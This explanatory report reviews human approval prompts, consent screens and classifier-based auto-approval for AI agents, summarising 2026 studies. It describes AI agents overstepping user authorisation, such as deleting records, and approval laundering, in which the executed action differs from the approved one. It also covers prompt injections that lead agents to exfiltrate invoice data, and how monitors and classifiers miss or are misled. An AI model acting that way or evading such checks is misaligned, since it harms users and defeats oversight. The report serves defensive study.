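When the server had only a label, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. The confirmation field stopped some attempts, but when the injected text did not mention the field, the models still filled it in and deleted the records in 127 of 169 attempts.

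### What better defaults would cost

Yao and colleagues calculated how three changes would affect the 25 open-source applications. The last column covers tools that their program flagged but that were not destructive.

| Default | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses because it can't ask | Harmless pairs in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
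| Every application displays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every application asks unless a label calls the tool read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Displaying servers' questions everywhere would help little because so few servers ask any. Changing the applications' own default would help far more but interrupt people much more often. Suppose an application now asks nothing, and its assistant calls flagged tools 100 times a day, including five destructive calls. If the mix of tools is like the sample's, the new default would make the application ask about nearly all five destructive calls and roughly 78 harmless ones, or about 16 unnecessary questions for each useful one.

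Accurate labels would reduce the number of prompts, since an application could run a search tool without asking if its developer had marked it as read-only. But this relies on labels that applications are not supposed to trust. The remaining 5.4% already consists of destructive tools labelled as safe, and the calculation assumes that developers label their tools honestly. An application could skip the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, which would catch tools wrongly labelled as non-destructive but would also mean more prompts.

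If every destructive tool refused to run without an answer, none would run unapproved, but the assistant would often be useless. Some tools would refuse even after the user had approved the action in the host application, because the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues propose letting applications declare that they obtain human approval. Across all 41 projects, this would prevent refusals in 14.4% of pairs but leave them in 65%. It would work much better if applications also started asking for approval by default. The server would still have to rely on the declaration being true, so a separate approval page may be better for servers that guard something valuable.

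### What triggers a prompt, and what it covers

Applications that ask for approval often do so only in certain situations. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 agent products and toolkits, 26 security plugins and 59 papers up to April 2026. It found that 15 of the 21 products let users approve actions during a task. This count is compatible with the lower numbers from Yao and colleagues because it includes features that are off by default.

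The products and research designs differ in what makes the software stop and ask:

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Gemini CLI in its restricted mode | Nothing, as long as the user reads each prompt |
| Leaving a sandbox, an isolated area with limited files and network access | Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode | Damage inside the sandbox, or anything a badly configured sandbox permits |
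| A match with a list of dangerous commands | Several plugins for Claude Code | The same command written another way |
| The user's own rules | GitHub's Copilot CLI | Cases the user did not think of |
| A high estimated risk | RTBAS, a research system | Actions whose risk it underestimates |
| Low confidence on the agent's part | Microsoft Agent Framework | Confident mistakes, including injected instructions that the model accepts |

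The sandbox trigger has the best record in products. Wang and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, that automatically approving sandboxed commands removed 84% of the tool's approval prompts. The trigger suits programming, where the agent can work on a copy of the files, better than it suits the shop's helpdesk, where sending mail and paying refunds affect people outside any sandbox. RTBAS stopped every targeted attack in its developers' experiments with only a 2% loss in the agent's usefulness, but none of the 21 products had adopted its method.

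Prompts also vary in how much they cover. Suppose the shop's assistant has to tell 30 customers about a delay. If the software asks before each tool call, the employee sees every recipient and message but has to answer 30 times. If it asks once about the whole plan, as the coding agent Devin does, the employee may have to answer before the assistant has looked up the recipients. The employee could also allow the mail tool for the rest of the session, but that would cover a later message to a stranger. For this task, one prompt that lists all 30 final messages would be better, provided the software sends exactly those.

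Granting a permission for the whole session changes the policy, although the option often appears as one more button on an ordinary prompt. Wang and colleagues found that in most of the products, such permissions only accumulate as a session continues. None of the products showed users how far their permissions had expanded.

### Defaults in Claude Code and Amazon Quick

Wang and colleagues found that in April 2026 none of the 21 products relied on a model to compare each action with the user's request. This finding soon became outdated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August a second model, the classifier, would by default review actions instead of the user in new sessions on several plans. In late October the company said it would extend this default to most Claude apps.

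Anthropic now describes auto mode as the starting mode for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or in VS Code. Leaving aside some exceptions, it handles an action as follows:

1. It applies any rule that the user or organisation has set to allow the action, refuse it or ask.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, which by default blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data outside.
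4. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A tool server can still require a person's answer by marking a tool with `requiresUserInteraction`. Claude Code then asks the user directly, even if a rule allows the call. This label is useful from any server because it can only make the application stricter.

Anthropic notes that Claude Code enforces its permission rules itself, so instructions to the model don't change them. The classifier reads the conversation, so an instruction such as "don't push" influences it, but that instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A rule that forbids the command remains, so it would be the better way to declare a freeze like Lemkin's.

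AWS says that in the web version of Amazon Quick, an action the user requests runs immediately. Most of the approval happens earlier, when an administrator connects a tool server and someone reviews each of its tools before turning it on. An administrator can also set the service to withhold new AI features until someone allows them. These checks keep out unwanted tools but do not examine individual calls.

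### When nobody is there to answer

If an agent needs approval while it runs unattended, the software can refuse the action, postpone it or proceed. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Codex CLI refused to delete a note when it ran without a user, because nobody could approve the deletion. The coding agent Crush asks for approval when a user is present and otherwise approves everything automatically. Amazon Quick's scheduled workflows also proceed unless their creator has added a review step.

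Crush's default removes the check when a mistake is likely to go unnoticed longest. For high-impact actions, the software should block the action unless the user explicitly approves it. MCP distinguishes between a user who declines and one who closes the window without choosing. A server can ask again later if the user closed the window, but neither response permits the action. An expired prompt, or an answer that an agent generates on the user's behalf, should not permit it either.

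According to Anthropic, an agent built with its toolkit and started without a chosen mode can make only tool calls that need no approval or that the developer's rules or code approve. The toolkit refuses all other calls. A stricter mode, `dontAsk`, refuses every call that would otherwise lead to a prompt.

Refusals can leave a nightly job half finished, and a frustrated developer may respond by switching off all the checks. Permitting only the few actions the job needs is safer, but the settings can be misleading. In Anthropic's toolkit, if a developer lists "read files" as an allowed tool and also chooses the mode that bypasses permissions, the agent can still run commands and change files, because the list approves tools in advance but doesn't forbid the others. The toolkit also skips the developer's own approval function for actions that an earlier rule has already allowed. A check that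 must always run therefore belongs in a hook, which is the toolkit's first step.

Postponing an action is usually less disruptive than refusing it. The shop's assistant could sort tickets and draft replies overnight, and queue refunds for an employee to approve in the morning. The software should store each request exactly as the employee will see it and check it again after approval, because a colleague may have paid the refund in the meantime. For actions that can't wait, such as shutting down a server under attack, the company needs a person on call or a narrow rule agreed on beforehand.

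## What people do when asked to approve

A refund that waits overnight for approval is safe only if the employee reads the request in the morning and can tell a fraudulent refund from a genuine one. Research on older software gives reason to doubt both. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that few people read or understood the permission screens their phones showed before they installed an app, and that people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when these resembled familiar ones. How well browser warnings worked depended on their design. People also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation.

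### Approval fatigue

Coding agents can ask for permission dozens of times in one task, and many users stop examining the requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About 48% of survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were judging themselves. One interviewee said the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

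People stay more careful with some requests than others. In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests.

Usage data suggest that this extra care rarely leads to a refusal. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic also ran an experiment, which provides better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

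Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it used the study to justify replacing prompts with a model. The testers' own files were also not at risk. The decline over a session is consistent with habituation, but people who click quickly get through more prompts, so part of the decline could be because they made up more of the testers remaining after 50 prompts. Even if testers working on their own projects had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have approved more than half of them.

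Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

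People can feel confident in an agent's work without having checked it properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but they often felt sure of the result while missing faults that passed the available tests. An attacker can exploit this trust. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people were given realistic tasks with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Attackers can also make approval prompts misleading, which is another reason to keep the agent's own description out of those prompts.

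### When the request itself looks harmless

Hossain and colleagues studied a case in which even the exact tool call doesn't reveal the problem. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions injected into one supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the mail tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer can recognise the violation only by connecting the attachment to the earlier copying step and to the restriction in the original request.

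To make that connection visible, Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, on four principles:

1. It repeats the user's restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. It shows the tool, file and recipient of the call that will actually run, as recorded by separate software.
3. It states the combined effect of the call and the earlier steps. For the invoices, it explains that the attachment was built from raw rows and would go to the auditor.
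4. It links that statement to the recorded steps behind it and shows any gaps in the record.

The screen doesn't label the request a violation. The reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

### Four approval screens compared

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Every participant decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

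| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, with the user's restriction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

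Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points between the first screen and the last. Organising those facts around the consequence may or may not have helped further. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the Ledger lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The Ledger was probably about five seconds faster than the log.

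The Ledger also did not help in some of the cases it was meant for. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

All of this assumes that the statement on the screen is correct. The statement comes from a monitor that uses provenance tracking. The researchers tested the monitor separately on 120 harmful and 120 harmless requests. It flagged 107 of the harmful requests, missed seven, and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. It wrongly flagged five of the harmless requests and reported insufficient evidence for two.

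The monitor also served as a gate that blocked anything it flagged or could not decide, with no person involved. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks when the gate was on. The monitor depends on a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, it caught 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. Blocking the undecided cases then cut the completion of harmless tasks to 77%.

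### Error rates when harm is rare

Half of the requests in the study were harmful, a far higher share than for any working assistant. If an assistant made 10,000 requests and 10 were harmful, then at the study's rates people using the conventional prompt would approve about 5.5 harmful requests and refuse about 830 legitimate ones. With the full design, they would approve about 2.4 harmful requests and refuse about 1,415 legitimate ones. If every decision took the median time, reviewing all the requests would take 92 hours with the full design and 45 with the conventional prompt.

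Stopping each additional harmful request would therefore mean about 190 more refusals of legitimate work and 15 hours of reviewing. That is worthwhile if the request would have emptied a production database, but not if it would have misfiled a ticket.

With either screen, only about one refusal in 187 would be correct. An employee who keeps finding that the refused requests were fine has good reason to refuse less often, and will then miss more of the harmful ones. The study's rates may therefore not carry over to real work. Half the requests its participants saw were harmful, and they made only 12 decisions and lost nothing by refusing.

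Anthropic's experiment was closer to real conditions. It put one dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones, and 86% of testers approved it. In actual use, Anthropic's users refuse about 3% of approval prompts. If these two rates applied to the 10,000 requests, people would approve 8.6 of the 10 harmful ones and refuse about 300 requests in all. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people at work wrongly refuse fewer requests than the volunteers did and miss more harmful ones. Better explanations also don't help people who have stopped reading them.

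The monitor appears to do better on both counts. Used as a gate on the same 10,000 requests, it would let through about 0.6 harmful ones and refuse about 580 legitimate ones. However, these estimates rely on rates from scripted cases with complete records. A company would also have to write down its restrictions before software could check them.

### Binding an approval to one call

A person who reads carefully is still unprotected if the software then runs something else. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which the action that a coding agent executes differs from the one the user approved. To prevent this, the gate has to tie the approval to the exact call. For a €400 refund at the online shop, it could work like this:

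1. The gate records the tool, the order, the amount, the card and the employee's session, and computes a fingerprint of this record, like the code that SecureClaw uses.
2. It displays the recorded values to the employee.
3. If the employee approves, the gate stores the approval with the fingerprint, an expiry time of perhaps ten minutes, and a mark that it is unused.
4. Just before the refund runs, the gate computes the fingerprint again from the call it is about to send. If the amount is now €450, the codes differ and the employee has to decide again.
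5. The gate marks the approval as used before it sends the refund.

Without the last step, an agent that gets no reply from the payment system might try again and pay the customer twice on one approval. Because circumstances change, the approval needs an expiry time, and the gate should rerun its policy checks before it acts.

The fingerprint has to cover file contents as well as names. In the invoice example, the agent could get approval for a harmless `report.csv` and then overwrite the file before sending it. Similarly, a command that runs a script can stay the same while the script changes. The gate can include the script in the fingerprint, but that script may call others, and at some point it is easier to test what the command does.

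### Asking less often

If too many prompts wear people out, the obvious remedy is to ask about fewer things. Users already reduce the prompts themselves, often badly. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that always allows certain shell commands. Many of these rules permit an interpreter such as Python, through which an agent can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

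Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because users may be approving only out of fatigue. A session grant is safer with limits. For example, the shop's employee could let the assistant reply to the customer's address on order 4817 until the ticket closes. This would end the approval prompts for that conversation without permitting email to anyone else.

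Asking people to write rules in advance does not necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on each action as it came up. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group that set them blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the other group.

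The rules failed mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when prompted. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since nearly everyone in every group was happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison between groups.

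With risk thresholds, the user no longer decides when to be asked for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which software first blocks actions that a rule forbids, then runs those that a rule allows, and sends only the rest to a person for approval.

Suppose such a filter removes 9,000 of the 10,000 requests, including two of the 10 harmful ones by mistake. At the conventional prompt's rates, people would approve 4.4 of the remaining eight, so 6.4 harmful requests would get through instead of 5.5. But people would spend about 4.5 hours reviewing instead of 45, and wrongly refuse about 80 requests instead of 830. The filter reduces harm overall only if people review the remaining prompts more carefully. Yan's study gives no sign of this. Participants in a third group, for whom a model approved eight harmless actions and left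 ten to review, blocked 54% of the excessive actions. The session lasted about 11 minutes, though, which is hardly long enough to cause fatigue.

Batching several actions into one prompt works best when the actions form a unit that a person can judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They evidently engage with the plans, although many rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern. A batch should not cover the whole task, however. *When Should Users Check?* (Salerno et al., 2025) reports that most agents let the user inspect only the final result, but that its 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

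### Automated approval by classifiers

Another way to reduce prompts is to let a second model answer them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that this is often the only alternative to constant prompting in commercial agents, and that users may have little or no control over the model's decisions. The most prominent example is the classifier in Claude Code's default auto mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and text injected into a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If this flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about the action before deciding.

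The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second stage also releases some dangerous actions. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

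In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Apollo Research later attacked an updated version with artificial misbehaviour, and Anthropic's improvements lowered the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%.

A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned provides less evidence about the classifier's effect. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but even without it, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, had a clearer benefit in the same test, reducing successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%.

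Auto-review examines only actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories. They also found ways to mislead it and say it should not be treated as a guarantee.

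Independent results are much worse when the user's request is vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three products tasks that deliberately left the limits unclear, such as deleting old files without specifying whose. The classifiers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. The researchers then submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating what the user permitted:

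| Product | Excessive actions approved, original request | Excessive actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These rates don't contradict the vendors' figures, because the vendors mostly tested obviously dangerous actions. In 132 of the 143 excessive actions here, the broken rule appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no classifier could have applied it. Stronger models did not reliably do better. The best argument for keeping a person involved somewhere in the process is that users do know rules like these, for example whether a colleague's files are off limits.

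One clear instruction at the start may use that knowledge better than a stream of prompts. When the agents repeated 384 tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an excessive action. But Yang and colleagues took those limits from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would leave some out. The classifiers also made mistakes that better instructions didn't fix. Even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because they seemed small or reversible.

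Like people, classifiers that read only the text of a command can miss what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports what changed to a model, and restores the old state if the model rejects the changes. On a benchmark that hides the harm inside such tools, harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Like any dry run, this works for changes to files but not for sending an email or issuing a refund.

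For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Its experiment suggests that this review will achieve little if it is just another prompt in a long session. Review may work better when requests for it are rare and the screen shows what the action would do, as in Hossain and colleagues' design. None of these studies tested people under those conditions with their own data or money at stake.
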